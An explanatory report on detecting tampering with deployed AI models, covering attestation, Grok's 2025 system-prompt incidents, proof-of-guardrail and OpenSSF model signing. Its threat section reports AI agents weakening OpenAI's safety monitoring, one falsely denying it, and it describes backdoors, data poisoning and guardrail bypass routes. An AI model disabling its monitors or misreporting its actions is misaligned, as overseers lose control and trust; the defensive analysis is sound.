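# Detecting unauthorized changes to deployed AI models and the software around them

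## What can be changed in a deployed model, and how a change can be noticed

A deployed AI model is a collection of files and running programs. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The scaffolding around them consists of the code that serves requests, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), the definitions of the tools the model may call, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors for misuse or malfunction. Anyone who can modify one of these parts can change what users receive, and users usually cannot tell that it has changed.

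Security engineers call this a problem of integrity, as distinct from confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the system running). *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that integrity gets too little attention. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their services running, and confidentiality at least has studies such as the one by the American research organization RAND on protecting model weights from theft.

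One broad way to notice a change is to compare the component, bit for bit, with a record of the approved version. This gives an exact answer, but it requires access to the component or a believable report from the machine that holds it. The other is to compare the system's behavior with what the approved version would produce. This can be done from outside the system, but it gives only statistical evidence.

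### The parts someone could alter

The weights exist in at least two places, a file on disk and the memory of the processors that run the model. Checking the file does not show whether the copy in use has been changed. The serving code loads the weights, assembles the model's input text and turns the model's numerical scores into words. Changing this code, or a configuration setting such as the one that names the model file to load, can alter every answer without changing the weights the developer released.

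The system prompt is probably the easiest part to change because it is ordinary text. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proposal for checking that a remote machine ran a model correctly, small edits such as swapping one name for another or flipping a negation can reverse a policy without greatly changing the model's scores for the most likely next words.

Tool definitions are also text. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* groups tool descriptors and agent definitions with weights, as components whose origin someone should establish before trusting them. The same applies to retrieval indexes, the document collections that a model searches to answer a question. Unlike these components, a filter or monitor can be removed without changing the answers to ordinary questions, so a customer who tests the service with everyday prompts would probably find nothing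 wrong.

### Who could alter them, and what each can reach

An insider can change more of a deployed system than any other attacker. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, describes how someone with privileged access at the cloud company or the developer can change configuration files, parameters or the model itself. That person may be able to manipulate the private data that the developer uses for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or retrieval. Insiders may also have access to the records that everyone else uses to check for changes, which makes them harder to catch than equally skilled outsiders.

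A supplier, or an intruder in the supply chain, tampers with a model before it reaches the user. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker with write access to the weight file of a freely downloadable model. The attacker could be a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over a publishing account, or someone who intercepts the file between the download site and the user. This attacker never sees the victim's queries or the model's replies, so they have to build the effect in beforehand.

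An intruder with administrator rights on a running server can change the system prompt in memory, which a comparison of files on disk would miss. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives this example and proposes monitoring the server for programs that attach themselves to the model's process, unauthorized writes to model files, and unexpected configuration changes.

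Another customer on the same machine needs no such rights. Cloud companies often run several customers' work on shared hardware, and *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) considers an attacker who shares a machine with the model and uses a physical weakness of memory chips to flip individual bits of its weights after loading. The attacker can change only bits in memory, but the file on disk and its signature stay intact, so checking the file would not reveal the change.

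The hosting company controls the operating system and the machine under it. Microsoft notes that a privileged host may be able to read or modify decrypted weights, credentials and data unless hardware protection covers the whole path, including the accelerator chips that do most of the arithmetic. Without that protection, the host may in practice be able to read or modify every part on the list.

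A provider can change the model it serves without anyone breaking in. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a provider that sells access to a customer's fine-tuned model but secretly runs the base model instead, or a distilled copy (a smaller model that imitates the larger one). It might also return stored answers to some requests without running a model. The provider authorizes these changes without the customer's consent, and the customer sees only the outputs.

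An AI system can change the software around it wherever its permissions allow. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported two incidents in which agents doing routine coding work weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* argues that a model with privileged access and enough autonomy poses an insider risk functionally indistinguishable from a human's. A check that catches an employee's edit to a monitor should also catch an agent's edit, provided the agent cannot change the check too.

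A state that owns the hardware is the hardest opponent because it has physical access to the machine for as long as it likes. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which produces many of the internet's technical standards, notes that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. A checker may therefore accept devices on its own premises but refuse the same type of device on someone else's. A state might also have authority over the factory that installs a device's secret keys, and *RFC 9334* warns that anyone who compromises that manufacturing step can forge the device's reports.

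### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

The basic tool for comparing bits is the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from any amount of data. SHA-256, a common formula, gives 256 bits whether the input is a one-line prompt or a huge weight file, and changing any bit of the input changes the hash. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Researchers have found such pairs for the older SHA-1, which is one reason Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay recommend newer security chips in *RFC 9683*, a guide to checking routers and other network equipment remotely.

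A hash alone shows only whether two things are identical, and someone who can replace a file can often replace the hash published next to it. A digital signature solves this problem because the publisher computes it from the data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the data and that it is unaltered. The OpenSSF standard for model files applies this method to weights. The protection depends on keeping the private key secure, since anyone who steals it can sign anything.

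A measurement is a hash of a component that a machine computes and records before running that component. A reference value is the measurement that a checker expects from the approved version, and it usually comes from whoever makes the software. Birkholz and colleagues allow a reference value to be a set of acceptable values or a range, which matters for software that is updated often.

Malicious software on a machine that reports on itself could still report the right numbers. The solution is to do the measuring and signing somewhere that the rest of the machine cannot alter, such as a separate security chip or a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and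 decrypts it only for the computation, so the protection should survive a compromised operating system. The guide also repeats one vendor's description of such hardware as tamper-proof against physical access, but attacks such as TEE.fail contradict this.

Every chain of checks must start with something that nobody checks, called the root of trust. This is the hardware, firmware (the built-in software that starts a machine) or key that everything else relies on. The manufacturer vouches for it, and the checker must decide whether to believe the manufacturer.

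### Measured boot

Measured boot shows how a machine can build a trustworthy record of its own start-up. A typical server starts in stages: firmware runs first, then a loader, then the kernel (the core of the operating system), then ordinary programs. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. It sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with between eight and twenty-four registers, each large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into a register. It can only *extend* the register, and the chip then computes

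new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If the register starts at R₀ and the machine measures a loader, a kernel and a serving program as m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register passes through

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ m₁)
R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂)
R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃)

so that the final R₃ depends on all three measurements and on their order.

In a toy version, the rule "multiply the old value by 3, add the measurement, keep the last two digits" replaces H, the register starts at 0, and the measurements are 12, 45 and 7. The register goes to 12, then 81, then 50. If the first two components swap places, it goes to 45, 47 and 48. If someone alters the loader so that its measurement is 13 instead of 12, it goes to 13, 84 and 59. Either alteration changes the final value, even though the serving program is the same in all three runs.

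The toy rule is easy to cheat. After altering the loader, a forger who could arrange a last measurement of 98 would bring the total back to 50. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find the compensating value. A malicious loader also can't erase its own measurement, because that measurement is in the register before the loader runs, and the loader can only add to the register. For this protection to hold, emptying the register must require a restart through the trusted first code. That code, called the root of trust for measurement, takes the first measurement, which Fedorkow and colleagues say a checker must assume is correct. If an attacker can subvert the code, none of the later measurements can be trusted.

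Early start-up happens in a fixed order, so the register can have one known-good final value. An operating system then loads hundreds of things in an order that varies from run to run, so no single final value is correct. The machine therefore also keeps an event log listing each measurement. The log needs no signature, because a checker can recompute the chain of hashes from its entries and compare the result with the register. If they match, the checker examines the entries one at a time.

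If the chain stops at the kernel, the operator has good evidence about the operating system but none about the AI model. To cover the model, the chain has to continue to the serving program, and from there to the weight files and the system prompt, with each hashed before use. Birkholz and colleagues mention the first of these extensions, in which the kernel measures an application.

### Remote attestation, step by step

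Remote attestation turns these records into something that a distant party can use. RFC 9334 gives names to the roles. The *attester* is the machine under examination. The *verifier* checks the evidence that the attester produces. The *relying party* is whoever has a decision to make, such as whether to send confidential data to that machine. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. Before anything else, the manufacturer installs a private signing key in the machine's security hardware and issues a certificate for it. The software's maker gives the verifier signed reference values.
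2. The verifier sends the attester a request containing a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The security hardware reads its registers, packages their values with the nonce and signs the package. The attester returns this package with the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, recomputes the registers from the log and compares the log entries with the reference values. It also checks how much time has passed. If any of these fails, the advice in RFC 9683 is not to trust the machine.
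5. The verifier issues a signed result, and the relying party applies its own policy to it.

The nonce lets the verifier detect a report that a machine recorded while healthy and submitted after an intruder had taken it over. The old signature would still be valid, but the report would contain the wrong number. A compromised machine could also submit a healthy machine's report as its own, so the verifier has to confirm that the signing key belongs to the device at the other end of the connection.

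RFC 9334 gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to run a machine-learning model on devices its customers own, without letting them see the model. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key to decrypt a copy already on the device, only after a protected part of the device passes attestation. The manufacturer, which owns the weights, is the relying party in this example. When a user wants to know what a provider is running, the user is the relying party and relies on evidence from the provider's machines.

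One company can run the attester, operate the verifier and publish the reference values. This weakens many assurances, because the customer must then take the company's word. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records of requests to AI services and their responses, acknowledges that if the signer is malicious, the record proves only that this signer signed it. It also states that it does not prove which exact weights were used or that there were no hidden prompts.

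### What a matching measurement proves

A successful attestation is evidence that certain components are the approved ones. Separate evidence is needed for each of two further claims, that the approved components are good and that they have not changed since the machine measured them, although people often assume that attestation establishes both.

Hashes can show almost conclusively whether the data they cover has changed. Their weakness is that they cover only what someone arranged to measure, which may leave out a system prompt that the operator edits while the service runs or a filter running on another machine. RFC 9683 excludes virtual machines and containers (ways of packaging software to share a computer) from its procedure, and AI services commonly run in them.

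Comparing hashes cannot show whether the original model was good. If someone tampers with a model before it is signed, the signature will be valid for the tampered version. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and RFC 9683 leaves it to the owner to decide whether a package is the correct one for the job. IAPS cites a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which created a way around the model's safety guardrails. Every exact copy of such a model has the right hash, even though it contains the backdoor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes an employee who adds a backdoor to the training data and removes the evidence after training. The client cannot detect the backdoor as long as its trigger stays secret.

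The usual advice is to check a component's origin separately. Microsoft calls for attestation to check the machine and provenance, which is evidence of where and how a component was built. It recommends both because an approved machine can load a poisoned component. Provenance reduces this risk, but the record of a properly run build would look normal even if the data were poisoned. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* likewise treats drift from a reference copy, the provenance of the weights and the security of the deployment as separate things to assess.

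Birkholz and colleagues concede that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a checker can only decide how old a report it will accept. A nonce proves that the machine signed its evidence after the checker's request, but the signed values may be much older. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, therefore overstates the protection when it presents the nonce as the common countermeasure to attacks in which a machine shows the checker one piece of code and runs another. Microsoft's approach is to treat access to weights and keys as a lease that expires unless fresh evidence still matches the approved state. This helps with anything the machine measures again. But if a server hashed its weights at start-up and someone has since flipped bits in memory, a new request returns a new signature, with the correct nonce, over the old measurement.

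## Changes to Grok's system prompt, and how a running prompt could be proved

Some of the best-documented unauthorized changes to a deployed AI system are edits to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The company also runs a version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, xAI twice said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without approval. Outsiders raised the alarm both times, after reading the prompt in February and after noticing strange answers in May.

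### February 2025: an instruction to ignore certain sources

xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February. About a week later, several X users pointed out that its system prompt contained the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. They could find it because xAI deliberately left Grok's prompts open for users to see.

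Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help, and that Musk had no part in it. According to eWeek, he added that code reviewers had missed the change. If so, "unauthorized" is a slightly awkward word for it, since the employee had the access to make the edit and it got through xAI's review.

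How long the instruction was in place is not public. The Decoder (2025) reported both the users' discovery and Babuschkin's confirmation of the reversal on 23 February, so xAI seems to have acted quickly once it knew. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, because the prompt was open and people caught the problem. He had a point, since people with no special access found a one-line edit and the company removed it, but this kind of detection depends on somebody happening to look.

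### 14 May 2025: one political topic in unrelated answers

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* cites questions about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary history and a wrestling match. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the *New York Times*, with documenting the behavior first. CNBC and Gizmodo then confirmed it independently.

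The episode lasted "a few hours" according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and xAI gave a start time but no end time. Some effects may have lasted longer. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder wrote that this may have been a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly included an instruction to be skeptical of mainstream narratives. xAI had not said whether the Holocaust response and the edit were connected.

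VentureBeat reproduces xAI's statement in full. The company said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes. In February the reviewers had overlooked an edit; this time, on xAI's account, the edit avoided them altogether. xAI promised three things:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files together with a history of every change.
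- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The statement did not identify who made the change or quote the inserted text. It also did not explain how the person got around the review, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new checks would have stopped the change. xAI did not promise to compare the prompt in use on its servers with the approved text. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* says xAI already has automatic mechanisms that detect changes, but the statement mentions only automated systems that catch problems with Grok's answers.

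Some users asked Grok what had happened. In several replies, it claimed to have instructions to treat the genocide as real. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered no. After xAI's announcement, Grok's replies blamed a "rogue employee", a detail that is not in the company's statement. A chatbot has no access to its maker's access logs, so none of these replies is good evidence about who changed what.

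### July 2025: a change that xAI made itself

Grok's worst episode of the year looks similar from the outside, but xAI attributed it to a code update, not an unauthorized change. On 8 July the bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly brought in old instructions that should no longer have been in use. The update was live for 16 hours.

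xAI said that its staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. They looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones make a difference. They blamed three passages, including one that described the bot as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another about reflecting the tone of the post it was answering. The company then removed the old code and apologized. Its account mentions no employee acting alone and no bypassed review.

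xAI had also edited the prompt on purpose a few days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend it added a public instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Czopek connects the antisemitic posts with the public edit, while xAI blamed the old code. Outsiders have no way to rerun the system as it stood on 8 July, so they cannot tell how much each contributed.

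On either account, xAI authorized the release. An integrity check would have detected the old instructions if xAI had recorded the text of the intended prompt as the approved version, but not if it had recorded the whole software release, which included them.

### Why a published prompt does not show which prompt is running

By July xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub for nearly two months. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison searched the history of those prompts for one of the passages that xAI had blamed, which begins "You tell it like it is", and did not find it. Grok had therefore run for 16 hours, by xAI's own account, on instructions that readers of the GitHub pages could not have known about. Willison attributed the omission to xAI updating the pages by hand and suggested that they should update automatically whenever a new prompt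 goes into use.

The GitHub pages are still useful because they let anyone see what xAI says Grok's instructions are and when it changed them. In mid-July xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. Willison (2025) could point to the exact sentence xAI added to stop this. He also recorded that the company later appended three words to a separate fix for questions about Grok's identity.

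Readers can hash the system prompt that xAI publishes on GitHub, but they get no hash from xAI's servers to compare it with. In remote attestation terms, they have a reference value but no measurement. Updating the GitHub file automatically would reduce honest mistakes, but xAI would still control both the server and the publishing program.

It is also misleading to speak of *the* system prompt. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed separate xAI prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on the website and X, for the reply bot and for a feature that explains posts. There was also text that xAI inserts ahead of requests from customers who reach the model through its API, the interface for other companies' software. Anthropic publishes the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, but these do not apply to its API, and the published versions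 leave out the descriptions of some tools. The institute found nothing published for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. (Its page dates the February incident at xAI to 2024, as does heise online. The reports from the time are from 2025.)

An obvious alternative is to get the model to repeat its prompt, which worked in February, but the output may be incomplete or wrong. Willison's post began with a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, then available only on a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its prompt. He later added that the refusal might be a display bug. Another user did extract a prompt, but Willison concluded that it was impossible to tell whether it was Heavy's own or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy had perhaps found by searching.

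A company that publishes its actual prompt can still change the model's answers in other ways. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI removed the February instruction. In tests in April, Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or an adjustment to the model's output probabilities. Different search results could also explain the shift, so the tests do not establish that xAI intervened. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about these other controls as well.

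### Proof-of-guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to provide a measurement from the running service for one part of the scaffolding, the guardrail. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, replies or use of tools, either with fixed rules or with a second model trained to recognize unsafe content. They consider a developer who offers an agent online and says that it runs behind a well-known open-source guardrail. Users cannot tell whether the developer has switched off or altered the guardrail, and the developer does not want to reveal the agent because its system prompt is a trade secret.

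Their solution uses a TEE, the isolated part of a processor described earlier, and works as follows:

1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which all of the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through. The TEE loads the wrapper and records its hash, *m*.
2. The wrapper then loads the private agent, including its system prompt. The TEE does not measure this part.
3. A user sends a message *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a reply *r*.
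4. The wrapper computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the TEE signs a document that contains both *m* and *d*.
5. The user works out what *m* should be from the wrapper's public source code and compares it with the signed value. The user also recomputes *d* from the conversation and checks the signature with the TEE platform's public key.

The value *d* ties the document to a single exchange, so the developer cannot attach it to another reply. Because the wrapper's code is public, anyone can confirm that it requests a signature only for replies that have been through the guardrail. If all the checks pass, the user knows that this guardrail ran on this reply.

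Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEE. They deployed it as a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where a user can ask for proof in the chat. That version leaves *x* out of the hash, so its proof covers the reply but not the question.

To test the checks, they changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. This shows that the software makes its comparisons correctly, but it does not test the TEE itself.

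The delay is noticeable but tolerable for a chat. The time to generate a reply rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds on one set of test questions and from 1.9 to 2.4 seconds on another. The time for a content filter rose from 0.42 to 0.55 seconds, and the time for a guardrail that checks facts by searching the web rose from 16.0 to 20.4 seconds. The increases range from 25% to 38%. Jin and colleagues give the average as 34%, though the plain mean of the four figures is 30%, and neither number is precise because the times varied so much between requests. Signing adds about 0.1 seconds, and the user's check takes 0.005 seconds.

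The cost rises much more steeply, from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, which is about 18.5 times as much. Over a 30-day month, that is roughly $138 instead of $7.50. Most of the difference comes from memory, because the enclave has to hold a small operating system along with the guardrail, so the developer has to rent a bigger machine. A service that already runs on large servers would probably see a much smaller relative increase.

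Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety, because the guardrail can be wrong. In their experiments, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe cases, and 41% of the cases it flagged were safe. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find ways past it. They give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof alongside false advice.

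The experiment's setup creates two further limits. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard both ran on outside servers that the wrapper reached through an API. The signed measurement covers the code that made those calls but not the models, so the user has to trust the outside companies to have run the models they advertise. The user also has to trust Amazon, whose software takes the measurement and protects the signing key.

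The agent and the guardrail run side by side inside the enclave, so if a flaw in the wrapper let the agent execute commands there, the agent could get around the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the part the developer keeps private to prompt text that cannot execute. ABC News reported incidents at OpenAI in which agents weakened safety monitoring. These incidents are a practical reason to keep such checks outside the agent's reach.

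As designed, the system would not have revealed either unauthorized change to Grok, because the TEE does not measure the system prompt. xAI publishes its prompts, so it has less reason for secrecy and could in principle put the prompt inside the measured program. An edit like the one in May would then change *m*, and the next user to check a reply against the published version would see a mismatch. The February edit would be harder to catch this way. If xAI had published the edited prompt as the current version, every check would have passed, and somebody would still have had to read the text and object to it. The measurement would expose the retired lines of July only if it included the code that assembles the prompt.

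The measurement would also have to cover the machines that run the model. If a small enclave attests the prompt and then sends it to an ordinary model server, whoever runs that server can still add text, much as xAI already does for its API customers. Users would also need a trustworthy list of approved versions, which the public log in Apple's Private Cloud Compute is meant to provide.

### Would a company have to report such a change?

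The Grok incidents came before the main reporting rules for advanced AI took effect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires developers of frontier models (defined in the law as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

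AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which in this law means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, in certain specified ways;
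- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An edit like the one in May fits none of these. The act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "adjusted through training", which rules out a system prompt. Even an unauthorized change to the weights would not count unless someone died or was injured. The deception clause covers what a model does, but a person apparently edited Grok's prompt. SB 53 also requires a public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model, but large developers set their own criteria for what is substantial in their safety frameworks. The act does not list the system prompt among the contents of that report.

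The European Union comes closer to covering prompts. Companies can voluntarily follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026. The Code's safety chapter, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that includes the system prompt. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that this requirement covers the prompts for all of a company's own products that use the model. On that reading, it would cover the prompt for Grok's reply bot on X.

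Companies have to submit the prompt, but they don't have to report every change to it. A company must update its Model Report when it has reason to think that its argument that the model's risks are acceptable has been "materially undermined", for example because the model's tendencies have changed materially. A prompt that introduces one political topic for a few hours would probably not meet that standard. A company must generally also send an updated report on its most capable models every six months, but it would have restored the old prompt by then.

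Serious incidents are a separate matter. The AI Act itself requires companies to report them, and the European Commission issued a form for the purpose in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The Code sets the deadlines according to the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
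|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code's own examples of cybersecurity breaches, cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, are much more serious than evading a code review, though someone could argue that the evasion also counts. The clause on fundamental rights seems more likely to apply. It would fit the antisemitic posts of July better than the off-topic replies of May, even though xAI authorized the July update and not the May edit, because the duty depends on the harm regardless of whether anyone approved the change. If an incident qualified, the company would eventually have to provide a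 root cause analysis, including any circumvention of its risk controls. xAI never published that kind of detail about the May incident.

The AI Office would also have to decide whether the prompts it receives are the ones in use. Chan includes this question in a proposed checklist for assessing companies' submissions. The suggested warning sign is a large inconsistency between the submitted prompts and those that third parties have extracted from the model. Willison found this sort of evidence inconclusive for Grok 4 Heavy.

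## Signing model files: the OpenSSF standard

Published weights are easier to check than a running prompt, because everyone who downloads a model should receive identical files. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of freely shared software, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing those files. In June it published a specification of the signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the project.

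Usually one team trains a large model and another deploys it. The model often passes between them through a hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Google's Kaggle where people share models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that nothing on these hubs indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had intended during training.

### From a folder of files to one signature

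Signing and checking a model works like this:

1. The developer's tool hashes every file in the model's folder. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, so that one signature covers all the files.
4. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file beside the model. This file also holds the manifest and whatever a checker needs to test the signature, such as a certificate. The model's own files stay as they were, so the method works with any file format.
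5. Whoever downloads the model checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. The tool then hashes the downloaded files again and compares each result with the manifest. A single difference makes verification fail.

The user has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign an altered model with their own key and the signature will still verify. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore tells users to decide whether they trust the signer before they look at anything else.

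Besides weights, a model folder normally contains a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works on, and configuration files that describe the model's structure. With the wrong tokenizer, the same weights would receive different numbers for the same sentence. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, therefore treats all of these files as a single unit. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine files from different releases and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing the whole folder on one of IBM's small Granite models. When the configuration file is deleted after signing, verification fails even though the weights are intact.

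Many deployments sign only part of the folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the text that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. The attack works where the signature covers the weights but not the templates. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but this practice is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as editable.

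The same format can cover parts of the scaffolding. NVIDIA uses it for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a strict check should also fail if someone has added an unsigned file to the folder. The verification tool can be set to ignore extra files, but NVIDIA advises against this for production releases unless there is a documented reason.

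### Company keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS allows developers to sign with different kinds of keys. The simplest choice is a bare key pair, where the developer keeps the private key and gives everyone the public one. This needs no outside service, but users must get the public key by a route that an attacker cannot tamper with, and the key contains no information about its owner. The developer can keep the private key on a special hardware device to make it harder to copy.

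A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular organization. The organization can issue the certificate itself or get one from an outside authority. NVIDIA uses this method, and its users download an NVIDIA certificate to check signatures against. Certificates suit companies that already run a certificate system, and they work on networks with no internet connection. The company still has to guard a private key for months or years and replace it if it leaks.

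Sigstore, an open-source signing service that avoids long-lived keys, is the project's recommended default. A person logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, while an automated training job uses its own identity. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the service issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log, which nobody can alter without detection. Long after the certificate has expired, users can still check for the right identity and for proof that the log contains the entry.

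An insider who can log in under the company's signing identity will get a valid signature, and the company will find out only if it watches the log. Sigstore's claim that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong. In its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), Sigstore tells signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity. A company can run a private copy of Sigstore instead, but then outsiders have no log to watch.

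Short-lived certificates also depend on Sigstore enforcing the time limit. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, reports a flaw that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access, which the short lifetime should prevent. Chainguard discovered the flaw and published advice on fixing it.

### The cost of hashing a trillion parameters

Hashing a file means reading all of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or about 1 terabyte (TB). Storage that delivers 5 gigabytes (GB) per second needs

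1,000 GB ÷ 5 GB/s = 200 seconds

to read it once, a little over three minutes. At two bytes per parameter, it takes 400 seconds.

A server has to read the weights to load them, so the time added by hashing depends mostly on whether it happens during that read or in a separate one. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed both approaches on 140 GB of data, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. A plain download took 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived changed that by less than 0.1%, while downloading it first and then rereading it to hash took 3,407 seconds, or 53% longer.

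Data reached his test machine at only about 63 megabytes per second, so a single processor core could easily keep up. With faster storage, the processor becomes the bottleneck. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If each parameter takes four bytes, that is about 0.25 GB per second. At that speed, hashing 1 TB would take more than an hour, and a server would need about twenty cores in parallel to match storage that reads 5 GB per second.

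Gan and Ghodsi's solution is to hash the weights on the GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, as they arrive in its memory. In their tests, this was up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor. The method also suits servers that send weights from storage straight to the GPU without passing them through software on the main processor.

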